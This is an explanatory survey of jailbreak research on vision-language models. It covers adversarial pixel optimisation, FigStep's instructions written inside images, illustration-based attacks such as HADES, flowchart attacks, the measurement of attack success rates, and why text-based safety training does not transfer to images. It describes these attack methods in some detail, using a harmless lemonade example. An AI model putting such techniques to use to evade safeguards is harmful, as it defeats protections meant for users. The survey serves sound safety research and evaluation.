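# Jailbreaking vision-language models: from text hidden in images to attacks that work through the model's reasoning

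## What a vision-language model is and what counts as a jailbreak

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes pictures as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and receipts, and answer questions about screenshots. Developers train most of them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request it would refuse if a user asked plainly. The first jailbreaks used only text, but attackers can also use images. Since 2023, researchers have studied how reliably models that learned to refuse from text still refuse when some or all of the request is in an image.

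### How a picture becomes input

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and everything it does afterwards is arithmetic on those lists. A picture has to be turned into embeddings too. Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and the language model.

A simple example is LLaVA, an early open VLM that Liu, Li and colleagues built from existing components in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Its encoder, CLIP, cuts the image into small squares and computes a vector of visual features for each. The connector multiplies these features, Z, by a single matrix, W, to produce H = W · Z. The vectors in H have the same length as the language model's word embeddings, so the model can process them in the same sequence as the user's text.

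*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, a later open model from Google, converts an image into tokens. An image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 patches, or 4,096 vectors. The model averages neighbouring patches to shrink the grid to 16 × 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens, and a linear projection fits them to the language model. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has a slightly more complex connector, a small two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). After this step, the language model has no separate channel for images. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the related Qwen2.5-VL as sitting in the context "like the embedding of any other token".

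Some models are built differently. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that converts images into discrete codes and adds those codes to its vocabulary, so a 512 × 512 pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no separate vision encoder, unlike its sister models. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) presents evidence that the 12-billion-parameter model's early and middle layers do the encoder's job instead. An explanation that attributes jailbreaks entirely to the connector may not apply to these models.

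### Safety training and how far it reaches

During pretraining, a chatbot's network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and it absorbs harmful material along with everything else. During fine-tuning, people compare or rank answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) lists helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as the aims of this later stage, and harmlessness includes declining instructions that could hurt someone. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse what its developer forbids, but it does not necessarily remove the underlying knowledge. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran et al., 2023) explains that the word "jailbreak" fits because the ability to answer is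 still there, locked up, and the attacker tries to let it out.

The running example from here on is a harmless one, in which a developer has trained an assistant never to give a recipe for lemonade. When a user types a plain request for one, the assistant refuses, although its pretraining data contained thousands of lemonade recipes.

LLaVA's training shows why this refusal might fail for a picture. Liu and colleagues first trained only the connector, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, with the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations about pictures, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. None of these three categories is meant to teach refusal. The training rewards vectors that let the language model tell what a picture contains, so the model should be able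 to read a photographed note that says "lemonade recipe, please". But no part of the objective depends on whether those vectors also trigger the refusal that the model learned from typed words. Gong and colleagues describe the visual embeddings as "only semantically but not safely aligned" with the text embeddings. The failure of safety training on text to carry over to the same meaning shown in an image is usually called the cross-modal alignment gap.

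The argument shows only that refusals are not guaranteed to carry over. A developer can also train the model to refuse requests that contain pictures. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes taking forbidden text requests, replacing up to two of the most harmful phrases in each with pictures of the same thing, and training the model to refuse the result. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model then refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice.

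*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test of ten open models. The researchers gave each model a picture and a neutral request to list the steps of the activity in it. Refusal rates ranged from 61% to 100% across models when the picture contained the forbidden request as written words, and from 10% to 93% when it showed the forbidden activity instead. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 79% of forbidden requests when they were typed, 62% when they appeared as words in a picture and 10% when they were shown as a scene. Part of that drop may be due to ambiguity, since a scene with a neutral question states an intention less clearly than a sentence does. The researchers also selected requests that models reliably refuse in text, which raises the typed figures. Still, the order of these refusal rates is hard to explain if the safety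 mechanism responds to meaning alone. The same order appeared both in models released as natively multimodal and in models made by adding an encoder to a finished language model, so the connector cannot fully explain it.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on the form of the request or of the answer. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that merely attaching an image shifted refusal rates on borderline requests by 23 to 51 percentage points in some models, while others showed no such effect. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found that five models refused harmful requests far less often when the user wanted a point or a box drawn on the image than when the user wanted a sentence. The average gap was 31 to 59 percentage points, depending on the subject.

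### Two ways for safety training to fail

The standard account of why jailbreaks work predates most of the research on image-based jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two failure modes and built attacks from each to test the explanation.

Wei and colleagues called the first "competing objectives". A chatbot has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse forbidden requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. Suppose a user asks for the forbidden lemonade recipe and insists that the answer open with a cheerful sentence of agreement. The instruction about the opening is harmless, so training favours obeying it, and a refusal would be a very odd way to continue after it. To check that the opening was responsible, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a bare greeting, and GPT-4 stopped giving the forbidden answers.

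Mismatched generalisation, their other failure mode, occurs because pretraining uses much more text, of far more kinds, than safety training. The model therefore learns skills that no refusal example covers. For example, the lemonade request could be written in Base64, a standard way of encoding computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both from early 2023, could read and follow such requests. Wei and colleagues thought this was probably because the models' safety training contained nothing so unusual, but they had no access to the data.

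Wei and colleagues' attacks based on the two principles succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts in their evaluation. The models they tested have long been retired, and their argument has held up better than that success rate. They doubted that scale would solve either problem, because a larger model still has several objectives and can understand more kinds of disguised requests than a smaller one. They concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

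Image input makes that standard hard to meet because it adds a large new skill all at once. Peláez-González and colleagues accordingly treat attacks through vision as a form of mismatched generalisation. They also add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for areas where safety training included some forbidden requests but too few, so that a small change to the input gets through. This may differ from mismatched generalisation only in degree. Attackers can also exploit more than one weakness at once. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

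### A definition, and what the attacker can do

"An input that makes a model answer" is too loose for measurement, because the same model may refuse a request on Monday and answer it on Tuesday. Gong and colleagues define a jailbreak by comparing probabilities. In slightly simplified notation, let Q be a forbidden query, J(Q) the attacker's transformed version of it, and M the model. Let S(Q, R) equal 1 if the response R achieves what Q was after, and 0 otherwise. Then J is a jailbreak if

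Pr[S(Q, M(J(Q))) = 1] > Pr[S(Q, M(Q)) = 1].

The transformed query must be more likely to get the forbidden answer than the plain one. The function S refers to the original query on both sides of the inequality, so if a roundabout request for lemonade produces a recipe for lemon cake, the attack has failed, even if the model didn't refuse. Any increase in the chance of success is enough, even from 1% to 2%. The definition also depends on how the model responds to the plain request. If a model already gives out the lemonade recipe nine times in ten when asked plainly, an attack has little room to improve on that, and a high success rate against that model is little evidence that the attack works.

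The definition does not specify how much access the attacker has to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights and gradients. The attacker can then calculate how changing each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen answer, and adjust the picture step by step to make that answer more likely, usually under a limit that keeps the changes hard to see. With black-box access, the attacker sends inputs and sees only the answers. The attacker can still optimise the picture, either by learning from many queries or by preparing it on an open model and hoping it also works on the target. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, tabulated 65 peer-reviewed works on attacks and vulnerabilities and counted 36 with black-box access, 16 with white-box access, 4 in between and 9 with a mixture. Black-box results are more directly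 relevant to commercial services, whose weights outsiders do not have.

Jailbreaks also differ in how many messages they use. A single-turn attack has to fit everything into one message. FigStep, for example, assumes an ordinary user with no earlier dialogue to build on, who can at most adjust settings such as the randomness of the answers. A multi-turn attack spreads the request over several messages and can use the model's earlier replies. Someone who rewords the request in ten fresh conversations is still making single-turn attacks, and whether a study counts those tries as ten attacks or one can change its headline figure a great deal.

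### Counting successes

The main measure of a jailbreak is usually its attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden requests for which the attack obtains a forbidden answer. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists measures such as the toxicity of the answers and the number of queries an attack needs. An ASR means little unless the reader knows who decided what counts as success and how many tries the attacker had.

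The judge is the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. In the inequality, S is a perfect oracle, but real studies need a substitute. Wei and colleagues sorted answers into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases, and did not grade the on-topic responses for accuracy. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and they warn that the biases of a single judge may shift the absolute rates. With only two labels, the lemon cake response must be counted as one or the other. If it counts as compliance, the same transcript is a success in one study and a failure in another, which is one reason published success rates disagree.

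Tries can move the figure even more. Under best-of-*k* scoring, an attack on a request counts as successful if any one of *k* tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.2 and five tries, this comes to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. With ten tries, it is 89%. An attack that works on only 20% of single tries can therefore appear in a results table with a 67% success rate if it is given five tries.

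The formula assumes that tries are independent, which can overstate how much repeating an attack helps. If a model always complies with one fifth of the requests and never with the rest, the average success rate per try is again 20%, but even five hundred tries succeed on only 20% of the requests. Real models fall somewhere between the two cases, so for repeated runs of one attack the formula is better treated as an upper bound than as a prediction. An attacker who changes approach after each failure can exceed it. Best-of-*k* fairly describes a patient attacker, who needs to succeed only once, but a best-of-five rate isn't comparable to a single-try rate.

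### Three families of attack

The lemonade rule also helps to separate three kinds of attack by the work they leave to the model.

- A structural attack changes only where or how the request is displayed, as when the user photographs a handwritten note asking for the lemonade recipe and the model merely has to read it.
- An encoded-input attack disguises the request by a rule that the model must undo in one decoding step, as when every letter of "lemonade" in the picture has moved one place along the alphabet.
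- A cross-modal reasoning attack leaves the forbidden meaning out of both parts until the model combines them by inference, as when a photograph shows lemons, sugar and a jug of water and the text asks how to turn these things into a summer drink.

Pictures with pixel changes computed from a model's gradients differ from all three because they contain no message for the model to read or work out. OpenAI's September 2023 system card already covered the two ends of this range, discussing screenshots of written instructions and prompts whose text and image are each harmless alone but harmful together. OpenAI countered the screenshots by running images through a text-recognition tool and passing the extracted words to its moderation system. That check would find the word "lemonade" on the handwritten note but no words in the photograph of lemons, sugar and water.

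## 2023: altered pixels and instructions written inside images

A text-recognition tool can't detect an attack in an image that contains no words. In June 2023, three months before OpenAI's system card came out, Qi, Henderson and colleagues made small changes to the pixels of a panda photograph (*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, 2023). MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, gave forbidden answers more often when the request came with the altered photograph than with the original.

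The method is older than VLMs. For a decade, researchers had made image classifiers mislabel pictures by using adversarial examples, which are inputs computed to make a neural network err. An attack on a classifier can only produce a wrong label, but a VLM answers in free text, so an attacker can try to make it produce any text.

### Raising the probability of a chosen answer

Suppose the attacker has the model's weights, a harmless picture x, a typed request t for the lemonade recipe, and the opening words y of an answer that the model ought not to give. The attacker looks for a changed picture x′ that solves this problem:

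minimise −log p(y | x′, t) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here p(y | x′, t) is the probability that the model produces y when it receives the changed picture and the request. Its negative logarithm falls as the probability rises, so the picture that minimises it makes the answer most likely. The condition on the right prevents any colour value from differing from the original by more than ε. On a scale of 0 to 255, ε = 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16. An attacker who doesn't mind a picture that looks like coloured noise can drop the limit.

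Attackers usually solve this problem with projected gradient descent, which works because the whole path from pixels to answer, through the encoder, the connector and the language model, is differentiable. Each step shifts all the colour values slightly in the direction that makes y more likely, then pulls back any that have crossed the limit. The attack repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times without changing the model's weights.

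The target y can be short. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, targeted only the start of the response, because they found that a model that has begun a harmful answer will continue it. For the same reason, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, trained images to make the model open with a sentence of agreement. This is what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives, except that the image makes the cheerful opening likely, so the user doesn't have to ask for it.

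Qi and colleagues left t out of the formula, so their picture was not tied to any one request. They optimized it to raise the probability of 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole. Then they paired the finished picture with 40 forbidden instructions, sampled ten answers to each and judged them by hand. With no limit on the changes to the pixels, the success rate rose from 50% to 84% for violence and crime, and from 49% to 91% for disinformation, although the 66 sentences dealt with neither subject. Researchers call an attack universal when one input works for many requests, as this picture did. Qi and colleagues compare it to prompt tuning, a technique that adapts a frozen language model to a new task by training part of its input. The starting rates of about one half also show that MiniGPT-4 had weak safeguards even without the attack.

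Carlini and colleagues reported a 100% success rate on all four model versions they attacked, but they counted any output containing a toxic word they had chosen in advance as a success. That is a much easier goal than getting a usable answer to a forbidden question, and they set no tight limit on the pixel changes. Bailey and colleagues tested jailbreaking more strictly, trying their pictures on 100 requests that had not been used to train them and checking by hand whether the model made a reasonable effort to comply. Their target was a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, a language model whose safety training included reinforcement learning from human feedback. They reported success rates above 80% for jailbreaking and for three other attacks, in which a picture makes the model print a chosen sentence, leak the user's text or assert a falsehood. The user may be the victim of those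 three attacks, for example when their assistant looks at a web page that contains the picture.

An attacker can also craft a jailbreak image without the language model's weights. In *Jailbreak in Pieces* (2023), as Gong and colleagues describe it, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh started from a picture of a harmful word and optimised a second picture, with no legible word in it, until the vision encoder produced nearly the same features for both. The optimisation needs only the weights of the encoder, which developers often take from public releases.

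### Why pixels are easier to search than words

The same formula works for text if the attacker searches for a string of words instead of a picture, but the search is much harder. A colour value can go from 120 to 121, and the gradient at 120 is a good guide to the effect of that change. But if the gradient indicates that the embedding of "lemon" should move a little, there is usually no word at the new position, and the nearest word may have quite a different effect. So the search has to test substitutions by running the model on them.

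A picture also offers far more to adjust than text does. Qi and colleagues point out that a 224 × 224 pixel picture occupies 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4. With three colour values per pixel, there are 256^(3 × 224 × 224) possible pictures, or about 10^362,507. Thirty-two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow at most 10^128 texts.

For comparison, Qi and colleagues optimised 32 text tokens for the same 66 sentences. The text search used about 12 times as much computation, but its result fitted the sentences less well than a picture altered within the tight limit of 16/255. On requests about violence and crime, the optimised text succeeded 24% of the time, less than the 50% success rate for an unaltered picture on MiniGPT-4. Carlini and colleagues got similar results with two existing text attacks, which succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4.

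Those low figures could mean that Vicuna resists attack or that the searches were poor. To check the searches, Carlini and colleagues used brute force on GPT-2, a small older model, to find short inputs that made it produce some very unlikely word. They then ran the text attacks to look for any input with the same effect, knowing that at least one existed. The better attack found one in 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so a text attack's failure was little evidence that a model was safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text searches would succeed, and a method called GCG soon found strings of odd-looking text that worked even on GPT-4 and Claude 2, though later work disputes how universal they were. Qi and colleagues had also cautioned that the advantage of pictures was not guaranteed and that better text searches might narrow it.

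### Pictures that fail on other models

A picture prepared on an open model is useful against a commercial one only if it transfers, meaning it also works on the target. There was some reason to expect this, since adversarial pictures often transfer between image classifiers and the GCG strings had transferred between language models. Qi and colleagues reported some transfer between vision-language models. A picture they made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, and from 9% to 18% on LLaVA with Llama 2. But they measured toxicity when a model continued provocative text, so these figures don't show that the target model would answer a forbidden question. The figures also come from the strongest of several pictures for each pair of models.

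Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran a much larger test, on more than 40 open VLMs. They optimised a single universal image against one model at a time and asked Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the answers were. Each image jailbroke the model it was optimised against, usually within 500 optimisation steps, but had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or language model. Images optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

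They then looked for conditions under which transfer does occur, and had to make the models almost identical to find them. Four of their VLMs started from the same encoder, language model and random connector, and differed only in the extra training data given to three of them. A picture optimised against the fourth raised the score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on its own target. Further training weakened the effect, and a picture made for a model after one pass through its data was almost useless after three passes. Pictures optimised against eight close relatives of a target transferred strongly, but none transferred to a variant whose connector had gone through a separate first stage of training.

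Schaeffer and colleagues take that exception as a sign that the way picture features enter the language model strongly affects transfer. They also suggest that a picture can be altered in so many ways that the search has an immense number of possible solutions, most of which may exploit quirks of the models it was run on. This would also explain why eight models are no harder to break than one. They do not claim that transfer attacks are impossible, and say they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated ones.

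In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, an October 2026 preprint, Zhang, Hu and colleagues report substantial transfer between models. Pictures they prepared on Qwen3-VL-8B had average success rates of 70% on InternVL3.5-8B and 79% on Gemma-3-12B. On two commercial models, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the averages were 42% and 47%, with GPT-6 as judge.

They start from the claim that successful pictures form connected regions, which gives the attacker many pictures to choose from. They base this on an experiment with two pictures that each broke Qwen3-VL-8B. When they blended the two in varying proportions, only 12 of 21 blends still worked. They then optimised a curved path between the same two pictures, and all 21 points they sampled on it worked. Without the path, the attack's success rate on InternVL fell from 70% to 28%.

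Zhang and colleagues also used information about the targets that Schaeffer and colleagues did not. For each target, they collected pictures, recorded how the target responded to them, and trained two small classifiers on the results. One predicts whether the target will answer at all, and the other whether the answer will be harmful. The search then favours pictures that score well on both. Removing either classifier lowered success on the two open targets to between 39% and 56%. The main transfer results also come from pictures made for one request each, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one picture that would work for all requests.

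So *Jailbreak Connectivity* does not refute the earlier finding, which concerned an attacker who had never queried the target. Two of its other results come closer. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with FORCE, a 2026 attack by Lin, Paren and colleagues, which they describe as making pictures rely less on features peculiar to one model. In their tests, FORCE reached 66% and 75% on the same two open targets. They also found that a single universal picture worked on 34 of 40 new requests on Qwen3-VL and on 22 of the 40 on InternVL. If these results hold up, the failures of 2024 had much to do with how researchers searched, as Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed. Keeping a model's weights secret would then be weaker protection than it seemed in 2024.

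### FigStep: an instruction that the model reads

A much simpler way to make a picture that works on many models is to write text on it, because any model that can read will read the same words. Gong and colleagues built FigStep on this idea. The attack needs no gradients or model weights and very little computation.

The attacker first restates the forbidden question as a statement that introduces a list of steps. To use a harmless example, "How do I make lemonade?" becomes "Steps to make lemonade." The attacker puts this statement in an image as ordinary lettering and sends it with a short typed prompt, which asks the model to complete what the image leaves unfinished and never mentions the subject. Because the typed prompt is harmless, it doesn't trigger refusals that depend on typed words. The restatement and the completion task turn answering a question into continuing a document, which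 a language model does readily.

To test the attack, Gong and colleagues took ten forbidden topics from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, had GPT-4 write 50 questions on each, and reviewed all 500 by hand. They put the questions to six open VLMs, first as typed text and then through FigStep. They tried each question five times and counted a success if any of the five answers was forbidden. Because they did not trust automatic judges, they read the answers themselves, about 66,000 over the whole study.

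| Model | Plain typed question | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-7B | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-13B | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat-7B | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-7B | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-13B | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Mean | 44.8% | 82.5% |

FigStep raised the success rate by a mean of almost 38 percentage points, but the gain varied widely by model and topic. MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-13B already answered most of the questions when a user typed them, which left little room for an increase. MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna-7B showed a smaller increase than most models because it often misunderstood the task and produced nonsense. For Llama-2-Chat, the increase depended on the topic. On seven of the ten topics, typed questions succeeded only 5% of the time and FigStep 77%. On the other three, which concern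 expert advice, typed questions already succeeded 67% of the time, and FigStep raised that to 96%.

Allowing five tries per question raised these numbers somewhat. With a single try, FigStep reached 82% on LLaVA and up to about 60% on MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM. If tries were independent, a 60% chance of success on each would give a 99% chance of at least one success in five. The measured rates for those two models after five tries were between 82% and 90%, so some questions must have been consistently harder than others.

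Gong and colleagues also compared FigStep with optimised pictures, using MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat and 150 questions that had never worked when simply typed. On questions about illegal activity, FigStep succeeded 82% of the time, the attack from *Jailbreak in Pieces* 32%, and the method of Qi and colleagues 30%. On malware, the figures were 86%, 30% and 10%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Qi and colleagues because their picture is not made for any particular question. GCG, the text search, needed 128,000 queries and succeeded 0% of the time on illegal activity and 10% on malware. All the image-based attacks did worst on hate speech, where FigStep succeeded only 38% of the time.

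### What the picture contributes

To find out whether FigStep works mainly because of its wording rather than its use of an image, Gong and colleagues tested the attack's components separately on three of the models, using a subset of 50 questions.

| What the model received | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Restated request, typed | 16% | 28% | 0% |
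| Restated request and completion task, both typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Picture of the restated request, no typed text | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| Picture of the plain question, with typed text asking for an answer | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The row with 60%, 30% and 0% is a text-only control that keeps all the words of the attack and gives the image's content as typed text. On LLaVA, the wording alone raised the success rate from 32% to 60%, and the picture added another 32 points. On MiniGPT-4, the wording added 12 points and the picture 60. Each of the 50 questions is worth two points, so small differences in the table mean little, but these differences are larger.

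The sceptic is still partly right, because the image has very little effect without the wording. When Gong and colleagues put the plain question in an image and asked LLaVA to answer it, they got no forbidden answers, whereas the same question in typed form succeeded 32% of the time. If safety training did not cover images, this variant should have worked about as well as FigStep. Apparently LLaVA could withhold an answer to a question in an image, and FigStep needed the completion task to get past that. The image of the restated request also fails without the typed text, because the image alone does not make clear what the user wants.

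Typed questions rarely succeeded against CogVLM, but Gong and colleagues found that it seldom refused them. It mostly failed to understand questions that came without a picture, and would reply that the image didn't mention any such method. Its 0% on the text-only control therefore reflects poor comprehension, and the jump to 82% cannot measure a gap in its safety training. The other two models may have a milder version of this problem, since the control removes the image as well as moving the words out of it. *The Uncontrolled Variable* found that an attached image can shift refusal rates by itself, so a control with the words typed and an unrelated picture attached would have better isolated the effect of putting the words in the image.

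### Forbidden and harmless questions inside the model

If the picture does weaken refusal, the model's internal vectors should show some trace of it. Gong and colleagues looked for one in three topics: illegal activity, hate speech and malware. For each topic, they had GPT-4 write 50 harmless questions to compare with the 50 forbidden ones. They gave the model every question as plain text, as the text-only control and as a FigStep image, and recorded the vector in its last layer each time. Because each vector has thousands of components, they used t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a two-dimensional plot.

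For LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, forbidden and harmless questions formed separate clusters when typed, both as plain questions and in the text-only control. When the same questions were presented as images, the clusters overlapped. Gong and colleagues conclude that the models distinguish forbidden questions from harmless ones in text, but that converting images into embeddings does not preserve this distinction.

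The plots are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it. Groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still be separated by a straight boundary in the full high-dimensional space. LLaVA also gave a forbidden answer to 60% of the questions in the text-only control, despite the separation there, so a model can represent a request as different from harmless ones and still comply.

CogVLM is again an exception, because its forbidden and harmless questions overlapped in all three forms, including typed text. Gong and colleagues hypothesize that this comes from its design, which adds visual components to every layer of the language model instead of relying on a connector at the input. Poor comprehension of typed questions might also contribute, but they did not test either idea.

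### Safety no longer came with the language model

In 2023, builders of open VLMs commonly took a language model that already had safety training, attached an image encoder and released the result without much further testing. This was fairly reasonable for typed requests, because a careful choice of language model could make the VLM much safer. MiniGPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 83% of the plain typed questions when it was built on Vicuna-13B, but to 24% when it was built on Llama-2-Chat. Under FigStep, which writes the request inside an image, the rates were 85% and 83%, so the choice of language model made almost no difference.

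Schaeffer and colleagues note that building a VLM can accidentally remove safety training. This may have happened to Llama-2-Chat in LLaVA, whose builders continue training the language model along with the connector. MiniGPT-4's builders train only the connector, so its language model kept the weights that had made it refuse typed questions. Those weights still did not protect it when the question came in a picture.

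Developers therefore had to test the combined system for safety, and probably train it for safety too. OpenAI had already done some of this for GPT-4V by training it on requests that mix words and pictures and by checking images for text. To get past those protections, Gong and colleagues developed a variant of FigStep that cuts the picture into pieces that are each harmless alone.

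## 2024 to early 2025: flowcharts, codes and scrambled pictures

In 2023, FigStep got past most open models with a picture of a written instruction. A year later, it succeeded much less often on some leading commercial models. In *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested FigStep's 500 questions on several commercial models. The attack succeeded on 33% of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 17% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 93% with Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max.

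Even the 33% figure overstates how well FigStep works on dangerous questions. In a similar run that Wang and colleagues broke down by topic, FigStep succeeded on 82% to 90% of the questions put to GPT-4o about legal, financial or health advice, which many people would not call dangerous. On the other seven topics, which include fraud, malware and physical harm, its mean success rate was about 7%.

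Wang and colleagues attribute the older attacks' failures to two features. The forbidden words are plainly visible in the image, so a model that reads well and has learned to refuse such words in images will refuse. The typed text is neutral, so a model that doesn't refuse outright often answers with warnings and ethical advice. Most new attacks in 2024 and early 2025 were designed to fix at least one of these problems.

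### Pairing a request with a related picture

Researchers had already tried adding an illustration to the lettering. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the key phrase in each forbidden question with a reference to a picture. Under the lemonade rule, the user would ask how to make the drink in the picture, which would show a glass of lemonade, the word "lemonade", or the glass with the word underneath. The benchmark has 1,680 questions in 13 subject areas and three pictures for each question, making 5,040 pairs of text and image.

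On the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, typed questions succeeded 41% of the time and questions with a generated illustration 45%. Lettering alone reached 72%, and adding the illustration made almost no difference. These averages include five subjects, such as financial advice, on which LLaVA answered most typed questions anyway. For illegal activity, the rate was 5% for typed questions, 23% with the illustration and 79% with the lettering. Most of the benchmark's effect on this model came from written words, as in FigStep, although the benchmark became known for its related pictures.

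HADES, the attack in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), gained more from the illustration. Like earlier attacks, HADES moves the key phrase from the text request into an image of lettering. An image generator then draws an illustration to go with it, and a language model rewrites the generator's instructions over several rounds to make the illustration more harmful. On open models, HADES adds a third image computed from the model's gradients. The full attack succeeded 90% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. Without the gradient image, it succeeded 72% of the time on Google's Gemini Pro Vision and 15% on GPT-4V. The illustration accounted for 20 percentage points of the Gemini figure and 12 of the GPT-4V figure. Li and colleagues think the illustration also helps a model work out what a request with a missing phrase is about.

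Part of a harmful picture's effect comes from attaching any picture at all. When Li and colleagues typed their harmful instructions in full and attached no picture, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 26% of them. Adding a blank picture raised the rate to 54%, and adding a harmful one raised it to 68%, so the blank picture accounted for about two thirds of the increase. A blank picture did not raise GPT-4V's rate.

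When Wang and colleagues ran HADES on newer models later in 2024, it succeeded on 4% of its 750 requests with GPT-4o and on only one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Flowcharts for the model to complete

FigStep gives the model an empty numbered list to fill in. *FC-Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives it a partly completed diagram.

Zhang and colleagues' attack begins with a small language model that breaks a task into steps. To train it, they fine-tuned an open model on 5,000 harmless examples, written by GPT-4o, of everyday tasks and their steps. The trained model also produced steps for forbidden requests. Ordinary diagram software then draws the request and its steps as boxes joined by arrows, in a vertical, horizontal or S-shaped layout. The attacker sends the chart with a harmless typed message that asks the target model to fill in the details. The attack also relies on a separate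 system message that gives the target model a role and a strong incentive to do the task well.

With the lemonade rule, the chart might have boxes for squeezing the lemons, dissolving the sugar and adding the water. The model would have to supply the quantities and explain each step. As with FigStep, the task looks like finishing a document.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also entered the same requests as text, with and without the generated steps.

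| Model | Request typed | Request and steps typed | One vertical chart | Any of three charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2% | 36% | 76% | 94% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6% | 16% | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 0% | 84% | 90% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 0% | 6% | 68% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 8% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The headline results are in the last column, which counts a request as a success if any of the three layouts works. This scoring matters only moderately for Gemini 1.5, since each layout alone succeeded on at least 74% of the requests. It matters a great deal for GPT-4o, where the vertical chart worked on 4 of the 50 requests, the S-shaped chart on 7 and the horizontal chart on 12, while at least one of the three worked on 15.

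The attack was also less of an advance against the better-defended models than the headline suggests. On GPT-4o, a single vertical chart did worse than HADES, which succeeded on 16% of the same requests, and worse than pictures with altered pixels, prepared on LLaVA-1.5 by the method of Qi and colleagues, which reached 18%. FigStep reached only 2%. On GPT-4o mini, an attack that scrambles the request reached 36%, compared with 10% for all three charts together, contrary to the paper's claim of the highest success rate on every model. The scrambling attack is allowed up to ten tries, so neither comparison is quite even.

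Zhang and colleagues then redrew the charts in five ornate typefaces that people find hard to read. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack's success rate rose from 4% to between 8% and 28%, depending on the typeface. The best typeface was picked after the fact, and 28% is only 14 successful requests, but the rate rose with all five. On GPT-4o, none of the typefaces helped. Mismatched generalisation may explain the change on Claude, but the experiment doesn't test this.

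### The same steps as text and as an image

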